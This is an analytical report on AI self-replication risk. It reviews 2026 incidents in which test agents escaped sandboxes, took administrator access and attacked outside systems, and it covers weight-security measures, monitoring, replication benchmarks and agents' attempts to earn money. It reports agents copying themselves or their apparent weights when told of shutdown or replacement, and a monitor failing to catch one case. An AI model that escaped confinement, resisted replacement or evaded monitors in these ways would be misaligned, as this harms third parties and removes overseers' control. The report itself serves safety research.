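That silence is weaker evidence than a denial. The agents came closest to OpenAI's own infrastructure between 13 and 19 July, when they gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. METR's investigation excluded this part of the incident, so there is no independent account of what the agents could reach there. OpenAI has since tightened access to model weights, a sensible precaution whether or not the agents could reach them.

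The OpenAI agents completed some of the six steps of replication. They left confinement and took control of other people's machines, but they are not known to have obtained weights or installed a working copy. The servers they took over only carried out commands, and the agents still depended on the model running at OpenAI for their reasoning. The effect of this dependence was visible on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside them ended their runs. All the main coordinators were among those that stopped, and activity fell sharply before Hugging Face had locked any agents out.

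On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Ending a run stops the agent but does not remove the files and credentials it left behind, which later agents can use.

There is also no evidence that the models had a longer-term aim. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) concluded that both companies' models had stayed focused on their tests instead of pursuing goals of their own. This is not entirely true of the OpenAI agents that drifted into working for the group, although the group's own projects were about passing the same test.

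### Faulty equipment or capable models

One explanation, which fits the Anthropic incidents well, is that people set up the tests badly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributed the incidents to misconfiguration, not to a model deciding to break out. Claude went through an open connection and, in the three incidents disclosed in July, used basic methods such as trying weak passwords. Anthropic still believes none of this would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. OpenAI also made ordinary mistakes, including the shared credential, the unsolvable tasks and the decision to let the test continue after the June alert.

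The other explanation is that sufficiently capable models will find whatever faults exist. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents got out through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. OpenAI closed the known routes, but the agents found a new one within a day of the tests resuming. Scale helps them. Suppose that only one agent in 10,000 would come across a way out, and that OpenAI launches 20,000 agents that search independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

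1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

These numbers are invented, but METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. The agents had a message board, so when one of them discovered something, all of them could use it.

The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet, but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it knew to be real. It explains even less of the OpenAI incident, in which the agents themselves opened a closed sandbox. Misconfigurations are also common. When Anthropic checked its recent internal tests, it found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had taken advantage of, though without compromising anything outside. A developer that repairs only the faults behind the last incident may leave others in place.

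### The remedies

OpenAI described its changes in the August report, and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some of Anthropic's measures date from a security drive that began in April. That drive had largely overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Removed the shared package-service credential from new research work | Asks testers to keep the keys to its models outside the sandbox |
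| Network access | Limits outgoing traffic to approved destinations; bars high-risk work from reaching the internet directly or through another service, apart from a cached web service | Blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default; keeps hacking tests offline by default |
| Isolation | Runs high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control | Moved high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger sandboxes and has models try to break out of them |
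| Live monitoring | Requires automated checks of the model's written reasoning when models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests | Uses a classifier that blocks a suspected escape before the command runs |
| Stopping a run | Expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a severe alert | Has the classifier end the task and alert a person |

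Giving every run its own credential would go further than removing a shared one. Each credential could be limited to what the task requires and expire when the run ends, and the logs would show which agent had used it. OpenAI does not announce this step in its report.

Blocking outgoing traffic by default would have prevented the Anthropic incidents. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the sandboxes already had no direct connection and the agents went through a service they were allowed to use, so OpenAI's new rule also covers indirect routes. The two layers of network control help only if one flaw cannot defeat both. Before July, the package service was a single point of failure, because an agent that controlled it had both a message board and a way out of the sandbox.

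OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It had run monitors of this kind on much of its other work, but not on these tests. The result probably overstates how well the monitors work, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve their detection of this behaviour. Anthropic found that its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its own incidents. But a separate monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to classify the whole thing as a simulation.

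Some of the easiest changes are to the test itself. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that each challenge has a solution and to state which systems are in scope. It also wants limits written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If a description turns out to be false, as it did for Claude, the model has no instruction to follow. Instructions alone are not enough, since the OpenAI agents ignored clear ones. Still, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the standing instructions and harness of its commercial products.

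Someone also has to be willing to stop a test. In June OpenAI's staff had an alert, knew which test had caused it and let the test continue. The new rule makes uncertainty a reason to pause a test rather than let it continue. The response may still be slow, because OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and they then have another 30 minutes to decide. That hour is about as long as Claude's malicious package stayed online. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

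## Obtaining the model weights, and how they are guarded

An agent running on an open-weight model can obtain the weights by downloading a file. The developer has already published that file, so its security measures cannot prevent another copy. The agent's first difficulty is finding a machine large enough to run the model. An agent running on a closed model would have to take the weights from one of the developer's best-guarded systems.

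Weights are easier to guard than most company secrets because they are a single digital object, so a developer can decide where the copies are and who may open them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, contrasts them with the know-how behind a model, which is spread across source code, documents and people's heads. Someone can give away a piece of that know-how in a short conversation. But weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker expected companies to confine them increasingly to data centres.

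### RepliBench's weight tasks

RepliBench's weight-exfiltration tasks require an agent to move a model's weights to another server. In some versions, AISI had encrypted the file. Models could get the weights out "under simple security setups" but struggled with more realistic defences.

The successes are unsurprising, since finding a large file and copying it across a network is routine for an agent that can use a command line. The failures are less reassuring now, because AISI published them in April 2025 and by July 2026 OpenAI's agents were using previously unknown software flaws to get through real boundaries. AISI's later RepliBench scores, which run to the third quarter of 2025, also cover obtaining weights, but they come from simplified tasks and are more than a year old. In 2025 AISI had still to test the whole process in realistic security environments, and was building ControlArena,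 a set of simulated AI laboratories, as a first step. The best recent evidence about obtaining weights is therefore what developers have disclosed about their own defences.

### Who can open the file

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, gives an unusually detailed account of defences for model weights. It describes some of the more than 100 new security controls.

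The most important control over access to the weights requires two people. An employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. A thief who steals an employee's password, or an AI agent that finds one in a file, as several agents did in 2026, still lacks the key and the approval.

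The two-person rule works less well for software, because a program that loads weights onto servers around the clock needs access that doesn't depend on someone being available to approve it. In August 2026, a year after the rule came in, Anthropic said it had been reducing the number of accounts, both human and automated, with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It had also begun to require its internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating.

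Encryption makes a stored file useless to anyone without the key. But the machines that run the model have to work with decrypted weights, so encryption protects them better in storage or in transit than in use.

Anthropic also restricts which programs can run on employees' devices and requires extra reviews for some changes to the code that surrounds the weights. It uses Claude to help with routine reviews, especially of less sensitive files. This saves time, but it also gives Claude a small role in guarding AI models.

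Other measures are meant to detect theft. Anthropic collects security records centrally and uses software to search them for unusual activity. It also uses honeypots, which are decoys that look valuable to an intruder. Its plans for these decoys, published in 2024 as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, included fake model weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open a fake file, so an alert from one is much less likely to be a false alarm than an alert about unusual traffic.

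### Why a slow way out helps

Most of these controls would be familiar to a bank. Anthropic singles out one as more experimental, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems where the weights are. Anthropic explains that this turns the size of the weights into an advantage for the defender. The time a file needs to leave is

time = size of the file ÷ permitted rate

With a cap of 1 MB (10⁶ bytes) per second, transferring a 1 TB (10¹² bytes) file takes 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. At 1 GB per second, it would take 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

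These transfer times matter because people need time to respond. Under the rules OpenAI adopted after July, staff may have up to an hour to decide to pause an activity after a severe problem is detected. At 1 GB per second, the whole file would be copied out well before the hour was up. Under the cap, only 3.6 GB would leave in that hour, less than 0.5% of the file. A team that checked outgoing traffic once a day would still find the transfer before a tenth of the file had left.

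The benefit is smaller for smaller files. A model with 27 billion parameters at two bytes each (54 GB) would take 15 hours to transfer under the same cap, so a daily check might come too late.

A cap also does nothing unless somebody notices the traffic and acts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a 2026 case in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used it for work outside their assignments. This access remained available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip, then contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights, and a steady stream of outgoing data should be easier to notice than extra questions to a chatbot, but two weeks is longer than the 11.6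 days in the example.

In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary" and gave no figure for them. It expected to lower them over time until even an attacker who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to remove weights undetected. Setting the limits had a more immediate benefit, because the company first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and by which routes. Anthropic added that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

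Limiting network traffic does not stop every kind of theft. Anthropic's list of attack routes also includes stolen devices, tampered software from suppliers and coerced employees.

### Five levels of security

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, provides the usual scale for comparing how well developers guard their weights. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights, estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, and defines five security levels by the kinds of attacker each would probably stop.

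| Level | Attackers the system should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals making opportunistic attacks |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those organisations |

Level 5 is still a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn it into requirements for data centres. It assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known. When Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement that level 5 was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

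The leading American developers are at about level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis from mid-2026, put frontier AI companies as a group at that level. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that the newspaper's sources placed both companies at or just below level 3. Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts them below it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3.

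Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact rating, but not to the main point, most of which Anthropic had already conceded. According to Faisal, the company wrote in an August risk report that neither its own security nor that of any other frontier developer was good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4.

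### The model as the thief

RAND designed its security levels with human thieves in mind. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an overview of the field, lists theft by people and a model taking its own weights as separate threats. Anthropic's early scaling policy included containment measures for risks such as a model that "autonomously escapes during internal use". In August 2026 the company said the risk of its own models "hacking out" of its systems had become more acute.

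An AI agent does not clearly belong to any one level. It may already be working inside the developer's network, which makes it more like an employee than an outside hacker. In 2025 Anthropic distinguished "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights, from "sophisticated" ones, who have such access or can request it for a limited time. A revision on 14 May 2025, the month Opus 4 came out, excluded all sophisticated insiders from Anthropic's level 3 standard, leaving only basic ones covered. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders. According to Faisal, the August 2026 risk report still put sophisticated insiders out of scope.

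By that definition, an agent that helps run the computing clusters would be a sophisticated insider if it were a person. The standard also excluded attackers able to build new attacks on previously unknown software flaws, on the assumption that only states and about ten other groups could do so. OpenAI's agents used such flaws in July 2026. Nevo had already warned in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI would strengthen attackers with few resources. An agent with both inside access and this skill would therefore combine two threats that the standard was not designed to stop.

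A developer has some advantages against an agent that it doesn't have against a spy. An agent cannot touch a physical security key or walk out with a laptop. The developer can also record every command the agent runs, read any reasoning it writes down and end its run at any moment. These advantages depend on monitoring, and OpenAI's July incident began in tests that its best monitors did not cover. Still, they are a reason not to treat a level 3 rating as proof that a capable agent could take its own weights.

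No model is publicly known to have taken its own weights out of a developer's systems, including in the 2026 break-ins. However, a company may fail to notice such a theft or choose not to report it. In scenarios staged by researchers, models have tried to copy what they took to be their weights.

### If open models are only months behind

One view is that closed weights are the main barrier to replication. The most capable models are closed, and they are also the most likely to complete the later steps, such as paying for servers and avoiding discovery. The developer can cut off anyone who misuses these models, as Anthropic did with the contractors, but not someone who has a copy of the weights.

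Open models soon catch up with closed ones, and in December 2025 AISI put the gap at four to eight months. The lower figure came from a general index of model ability, and the higher one from METR's tests of how long a task a model can complete. AISI suggests the figures may differ because open models do worse on long tasks, or because their developers concentrate on the popular benchmarks that make up the index. AISI treats eight months as an upper bound, but it is probably the better guide for replication, which takes many steps in sequence.

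The estimate is now a year old, and AISI was unsure which way the gap would move. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that, according to researchers, China's adoption of open-weight models was closing its gap in AI capability with the United States. Guarding the weights does not stop all of this catching up. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes a warning from the NSA, CISA and the FBI that AI companies based in China were using distillation on American models, which means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them. The new model can have some of the original's abilities, though it is not a copy. Limiting outgoing data does little to prevent distillation, because the developer sells the model's answers.

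Governments or developers could slow the process by restricting open releases, but that would sacrifice some of the innovation and independent scrutiny that AISI credits open models with enabling. Supporters of open models are also organised. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), which covers the summer's break-ins, also reports on an open letter about the importance of open-weight models.

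How much the gap of some months between closed and open models matters depends on what makes a replicating system dangerous. Suppose replication requires a fixed level of ability, and a closed model first reaches it in January. If the gap holds, an open model reaches the same level between May and September, and an agent can then download a model as capable as the one the closed developer is guarding. In that case, perfect security would delay access to a capable enough model by four to eight months.

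But the required level of capability may rise, because cloud providers, banks and security teams use AI too. If they have the latest closed models, a system running on an older open model may be unable to get past their defences. A stolen frontier model would not have this disadvantage, so guarding closed weights would remain useful for as long as open models lagged behind closed ones.

The second argument is stronger for steps where somebody is actively looking for the intruder, such as passing a bank's fraud checks, than for breaking into a server that nobody has updated in years. A model that can break into such a server today will still be able to do so when better models exist, and the open models that anyone can already download may be good enough for this.

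## Obtaining machines, money and accounts

An open model's weights are free to download, but running them takes a powerful processor, and most people who need one rent it by the hour from a cloud provider. To rent one lawfully, an agent needs an account with the provider, an identity that the provider or a payment firm will accept, a means of payment, and enough income to cover the bill. An agent that takes over somebody else's computer needs none of these, but it does need the skills to break in.

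Unlike the other requirements, a legal identity cannot be gained through skill. Banks must by law verify their customers' identities, and the law does not recognise software as a person who can open an account or sign a contract. An agent can therefore lawfully rent a machine only in the name of a person or company that has agreed to this. An agent that passed an identity check on its own behalf would have done so by deception.

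### Four results from RepliBench

RepliBench, AISI's test of the individual steps, covered obtaining machines, money and accounts in simulation. One family of tasks required the agent to sign up with Amazon Web Services, a large cloud provider, and confirm the account by email and text message. AISI found that the best models in early 2025 handled providers' websites well and could choose a machine of the right size. They could also create a Bitcoin wallet and send money from it.

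Models had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. They always failed the identity check, which AISI described as simple. It required a fabricated identity document and a matching photograph, and the models' attempts were often crude.

It is a poor guide to current ones, because image generators have improved since then and AISI's later averages do not show how models did on this one task.

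### Agents that tried to earn money in 2026

Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a trial with real money. The startup gave an agent a live iPhone app with 61 users, its own computer, an email address, a bank account holding $250 and a payment card with $100 on it. It told the agent to grow the business as much as possible and let it run for 24 hours.

The agent earned nothing. It finished with 66 users and $250.50, having spent $99.50 on a campaign that paid 50 people to test the app. It designed the campaign to give testers a reason to buy the product, which would have made the sales figures look better. Bottleneck Labs put the total loss at $447. The startup also gave the model unlimited computing, so the agent didn't have to pay for what would have been its largest expense.

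The agent spent most of the day looking for somewhere to advertise. Bot detection made this very difficult, and the agent could not log in properly to two advertising services. Even with a real bank account and card, it had trouble paying, partly because of a fault in the bank's system. It also lost three hours because the web browser had used up the computer's memory, which the agent apparently didn't notice. The trial covered only one agent running one business for a day, and few human founders make money on their first day either, so it is more useful as a record of obstacles than as an estimate of what agents can earn.

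A larger but messier sample comes from iLands, an app on which people set up agents and pay for their computing in the hope that the agents will earn more than they cost. *Viral AI Agents Are Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are* (Koebler, 2026) describes hundreds of emails from these agents, many offering articles about the agents' own lack of income. One agent reported earning $0 in 78 days. Another had made a single sale, to the person who created it. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent with no orders in 26 days and a computing budget that shrank with every action.

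These agents wrote to journalists because they had no customers. An agent with plenty of work would have had less reason to write, so the sample probably leaves out any successes. The agents also reported the figures themselves. Still, strangers with full inboxes mostly ignored the agents' requests, whereas simulated people in RepliBench sometimes gave money. The iLands agents also had no control over whether they kept running. After Koebler contacted the company, its founder restarted some agents that had run out of money.

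### The argument for a loop

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that earning and copying could reinforce each other. An agent would do paid work online, use the money to pay for its computing, and spend any surplus on renting another machine and installing a copy there. The copy could then earn money and pay for further copies. They call this "a near-term possibility".

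They divide the route into four levels. At the first, a human sponsor pays for everything and can end the agent by withdrawing support. At the second, the agent covers its own costs but still depends on one host, which can shut it down however much money it has. An agent at the third level can set up copies with other hosts. At the fourth, it can also change its own methods when prices, rules or defences change. To reach the second level, an agent must meet a break-even condition:

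expected income ≥ model use + tools + cloud rental + transaction fees + failed attempts

The cost of failed attempts is easy to overlook. An agent that needs five attempts to finish a job has to cover all five from a customer's payment for one.

Qu and colleagues rely on cryptocurrency because software cannot readily open a bank account. A cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent hold and send money, but a cloud provider can still refuse the agent as a customer, ask who is renting the machine, or close the account.

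The paper cites the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, on which leading agents completed 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. Small early mistakes tend to spoil long jobs, and agents that modify themselves often break something that used to work. The 2.5% figure dates from 2025 and probably understates what agents can do now, because they have since become much better at long tasks. The paper also acknowledges that no good test measures an agent's income and costs together. This gap is harder to dismiss, because without such a test, people could mistake a rise in agents' ability to finish jobs for a rise in profit.

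In reply to the objection that agents cannot support themselves, Qu and colleagues argue that an agent does not have to be profitable at everything or all the time. It could specialise in one kind of work, or run only when work is available. The argument for specialising is persuasive, but the argument for running intermittently is weaker, because an agent that shuts down to save rent needs something else to find its next job and restart it.

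### What a copy has to earn

Breaking even keeps one copy running, but a population of copies also has to pay for replacements. Let *r* be a copy's income per day and *c* its running cost per day. Let *K* be the cost of setting up one new copy, including failed attempts, and *L* the number of days a copy runs before it stops for good. If each copy pays for *n* new ones during its life, it can afford them only if

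*r* > *c* + *nK*/*L*

With *n* = 1, each copy replaces itself and the number of copies stays level. The number grows only if *n* is above 1.

A single H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, usually has 80 GB of memory, enough for the 27-billion-parameter model that copied itself in the trials by Air and colleagues. Customers were paying $2.74 an hour for one in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), although the median advertised price was $3.53. At the lower price, a day's rent is

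24 × $2.74 = $65.76

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the cost of setting up a copy, so the $200 used below is invented. The table counts only rent and set-up costs.

| How long each copy runs | Daily income needed to replace itself (*n* = 1) | Daily income needed to double in number (*n* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $72 | $79 |
| 5 days | $106 | $146 |
| 1 day | $266 | $466 |

Rent is nearly all the cost of a copy that runs for a month, and increasing the number of such copies costs little more than maintaining it, but set-up is most of the cost if a provider closes the copy's account after a day. A provider that finds such accounts quickly therefore removes individual copies and also raises the income that every remaining copy needs.

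None of these sums is large. One $500 freelance job a week would cover the rent on an H100, with about $40 left over, but the published earnings are lower. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's report of an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly $29 a day. That is less than half the rent on an H100 and slightly less than the rent on an older A100. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) lists the A100 from $1.35 an hour, or $32.40 a day.

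Larger models need more memory or newer processors, which cost more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of the newer B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, or about $228 a day. One processor can work on several jobs at once, which spreads the rent across them.

The condition also applies only in the long run. If somebody gives an agent $10,000 to start with, that pays for about 152 days on one H100, even if the agent never earns anything.

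### The person who lends a name

The human help that AISI mentioned in its warning about replication need not be skilled at this stage. A person who opens an account in their own name and lets an agent use it removes the only obstacle that every model AISI tested failed to overcome.

All the 2026 evidence about earning comes from agents that already had this help. Bottleneck Labs gave its agent a bank account, and the owners of iLands agents pay for the agents' computing. Smaller favours also count as help. When a bot check kept the Bottleneck Labs agent off a patient support group's forum, it emailed the group's founder, who agreed to post about the app on its behalf. The founder had no harmful purpose, and the app was ordinary.

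A person might sponsor a self-copying agent for profit, as an experiment or out of malice. Qu and colleagues describe profit-making arrangements in which copies share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer a sort of tax. They expect these arrangements to appear before fully independent agents do, because they reward the developer. One processor costs about $66 a day, which a hobbyist could afford. The first agents to rent their own machines outside a laboratory will therefore probably have a person's willing help, which makes this step partly a problem of misuse.

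An account borrowed from a real person gives the authorities some advantages, because it leaves a record of who opened it and who paid, and the account holder can be held responsible for what happens on it. Qu and colleagues doubt that legal liability will deter everyone, since an agent may carry on after its builder has lost interest or control. They are probably right, but a copy that moves to a different provider needs another account there, and a lender who has lost interest is unlikely to open one. How far an agent can get with one borrowed account depends on how many machines it may rent through that account.

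### Checks by cloud and payment firms

Cloud providers commonly limit how many powerful processors a new customer can rent until the customer has a payment history or has asked for more. They introduced these limits mainly because of unpaid bills and stolen cards, but the limits also stop an AI system from using one new account to run a hundred copies of itself overnight, and they give the provider time to notice that something is wrong.

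Payment firms and cloud providers also look for fraud after an account has opened, for instance by checking whether a card's owner recognises a charge or whether an account's use suddenly changes. In the budget, good detection shortens *L* and raises *K*. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated renting, adding costs or delays for fully automated customers, and asking for a human at sensitive points. But many businesses now legitimately use agents to manage their servers, so automation alone is no longer a sign of trouble, and a provider that treated it as one would turn away good customers.

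Banks have to check their customers' identities, but American cloud providers have had more freedom to decide how much to ask. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed in January of that year, would require US providers of rented computing to verify the identity of foreign customers. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024) explains that each provider would have to set up a customer identification programme, and traces the proposal to executive orders of January 2021 and October 2023. President Trump revoked the October 2023 order in January 2025.

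The proposal does not appear to have become law. The policy tracker AGORA lists the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as neither enacted nor finalised, though its copy of the text dates from March 2025. A narrower bill followed in June 2026. IANS (2026) reports in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* that the bill would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, which is a good deal weaker than requiring them to check their customers.

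A rule that did take effect, on 19 November 2026, is instead meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around export restrictions on advanced chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The US government had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley (2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule narrows that position. Suppliers now need a licence to supply advanced chips when they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

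This gives data centres a reason to find out more about their biggest customers, but it hardly affects small ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, and one H100 has about 15,800. A customer would need roughly 760 H100s to reach the threshold, while an agent running a 27-billion-parameter model needs one.

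## Installing a working copy, on instruction and under pressure

A rented GPU gives an agent enough memory to run a copy of itself, but the agent still has to transfer the weights and the harness, install inference software that suits the GPU, load the weights and connect the harness to that software. Moving the files is usually easy. In the March 2025 trials by Pan and colleagues, agents moved the whole folder in one go about 90% of the time. Starting the model could be harder. One agent could not find the program it needed, then pointed that program at the wrong file and had to search its own code for the right file.

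A target machine may have too little memory to run a copy. The target in those trials had a single 80 GB GPU, and Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models in the study, takes up about 145 GB at two bytes per parameter. It could run there only in a compressed form, such as half a byte per parameter (about 36 GB).

The agent also has to check that the copy responds, because a program can start without working. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure in which the agent started a dummy server and treated it as its model.

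### The Fudan trials

In that December 2024 study, also from Fudan University, researchers told an agent to replicate itself and then left it alone. They ran ten trials with each of two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Llama succeeded in five trials and Qwen in nine, and neither model refused. In one failed trial, the agent suspected that two programs were competing for the same network connection and shut down its own model, which ended the run.

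In these trials, the copy ran on the same machine as the original. The researchers had first made the experiment work between two computers on a local network, but for safety they collected their figures on one isolated machine. The 50% and 90% success rates therefore cover only starting a second copy, not reaching another machine.

The March 2025 study partly closed this gap. The agent had to copy itself into another container, a walled-off environment that behaves like a separate computer, although both containers were on one physical server. Of 32 systems, 11 made a working copy at least once in ten trials. Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-32B each succeeded seven times. Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded three times. Systems built on more capable models tended to do better, with a correlation of 0.69 between success rate and score on LiveBench, a broad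 test of language models.

Ten trials per system is a small number. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% (a 95% confidence interval). The count of 11 is also probably too low, because a system that succeeds once in ten attempts on average would still fail ten times in a row with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Pan and colleagues also made the target machine harder for the Qwen2.5-72B agent to use by removing software, occupying the network connections it needed, or leaving too little disk space. The agent still installed a copy. To make room, it deleted files already on the target, so an agent that is good at installing itself could damage even a machine it has permission to use.

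### What the researchers supplied

However, the agents started with nearly everything they needed. They had a folder containing their weights, their harness and the scripts for starting the model. The instruction included login details for a machine with a suitable GPU. The harness prompted them to list what was missing and to plan three steps ahead. The researchers had left some packages off the list of required software, so the agents had to notice the gaps. Otherwise, the job was much like a system administrator's when moving a service to a new server, and nobody was trying to stop it.

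These trials do not show an escape, so the objection is partly right. Pan and colleagues partly accept it, since they treat obtaining machines as a separate ability. But the result is not trivial, because METR's agents in 2023 also had help with accounts and none managed to install the much smaller GPT-J. An agent running on an open-weight model can download its weights anyway, so supplying the files gives it little extra help. Supplying the machine and the login helps more, but owners may well give an agent both to manage their servers.

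Pan and colleagues suggest that OpenAI and Google found less ability because their harnesses did not draw it out. That is possible, but the tasks also differed. The companies' tests involved installing someone else's model, while the Fudan agents had a complete working example of themselves to study. The comparison does not show how much of the difference in results came from the harnesses and how much from the working example.

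### Why the authors call it a red line

The "red line" comes from an international consensus statement by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others. It rules out any AI system copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help. Pan and colleagues take this seriously because a separate copy keeps running when somebody shuts down the original, and a copy with the same abilities can make further copies until nobody controls how many there are.

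The December study demonstrated both on a small scale, each time with an instruction written by a person. In one case, the researchers added code instructing the agent to copy itself whenever somebody tried to stop it, and a copy kept running after the original had stopped. In another, they told the agent to make a copy and pass on the instruction to replicate, which it did.

Whether the trials crossed the line depends on how one reads the statement. The trials showed that the systems could copy themselves, but the researchers had approved the copying and helped by providing a machine and a login. The study's warning that AI systems might form a species and collude against people goes far beyond what a few dozen trials on isolated equipment can support.

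### SOCK and the trouble with staying running

The tasks in *SOCK*, the September 2025 benchmark with 26 successes in 40, are smaller. An agent has to copy its own code into a folder, start a second process, keep a process running in the background, schedule a program to restart, and copy its code into a neighbouring container. None of the tasks involves model weights. The default limits are about 1 GB of disk space and 10 MB of network traffic, far too little for a capable model.

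Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5 passed all five tasks, while GPT-5 and three Claude models passed only two each. The paper does not report refusals separately, so some of these failures may be refusals rather than a lack of ability. The overall score is even harder to interpret, because it combines success with speed, resource use and how noticeable the agent's actions were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks but received the same score as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed five.

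The main obstacles were keeping a program running after the action that started it had ended, and copying between containers. Some agents also far exceeded their computing budget. The paper also lists keeping track of context and coordinating several agents as obstacles, but every task ends after one copy, so the benchmark offers little evidence about coordination.

### Copying that nobody asked for

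Pan and colleagues also describe a case in which nobody told the agent to copy itself. Qwen2.5-72B read in a file that its operators would permanently shut down and replace the current version because of its self-replication risk. Its task was to analyse the file and try to keep the system and its processes running during the upgrade. It set up a copy of itself on another server.

The task called for continuity and the file mentioned self-replication, so the agent had been given both a reason to copy itself and the idea of doing so. Pan and colleagues nevertheless present this as spontaneous replication. They report one success but don't give a success rate.

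Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published related experiments in December 2024 in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*. The instructions gave agents a goal and stressed it. The agents then came across notes saying that a new model would replace them, which would have stopped them from pursuing the goal. Some copied what they took to be their own weights to another server. The files were not real weights, so the tests show that agents tried to copy themselves, but not that they could install a working copy.

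### Agents on a computing cluster

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, looked for unrequested copying in more ordinary work. They ran 21 versions of models from 2024 and 2025 on Kubernetes, widely used software that runs a service as several identical copies and adds or removes copies on request. They tested each version ten times in each of two situations. Copying was easy because Kubernetes carried out most of the steps. For closed models, the new copies contained only the agent software, so they were not replicas in the strict sense.

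In the first situation, the agent had to restore its service to a healthy state after too many requests overloaded it. Adding copies is the normal remedy, though the instruction did not mention it, and the researchers counted the task as complete only if the agent had at least three copies. Eighteen of the 21 versions added a copy in at least one trial, which mostly shows that they understood the task.

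The more informative measure is the overuse rate, the share of trials in which an agent made more copies than it needed:

overuse rate = trials with too many copies ÷ all trials

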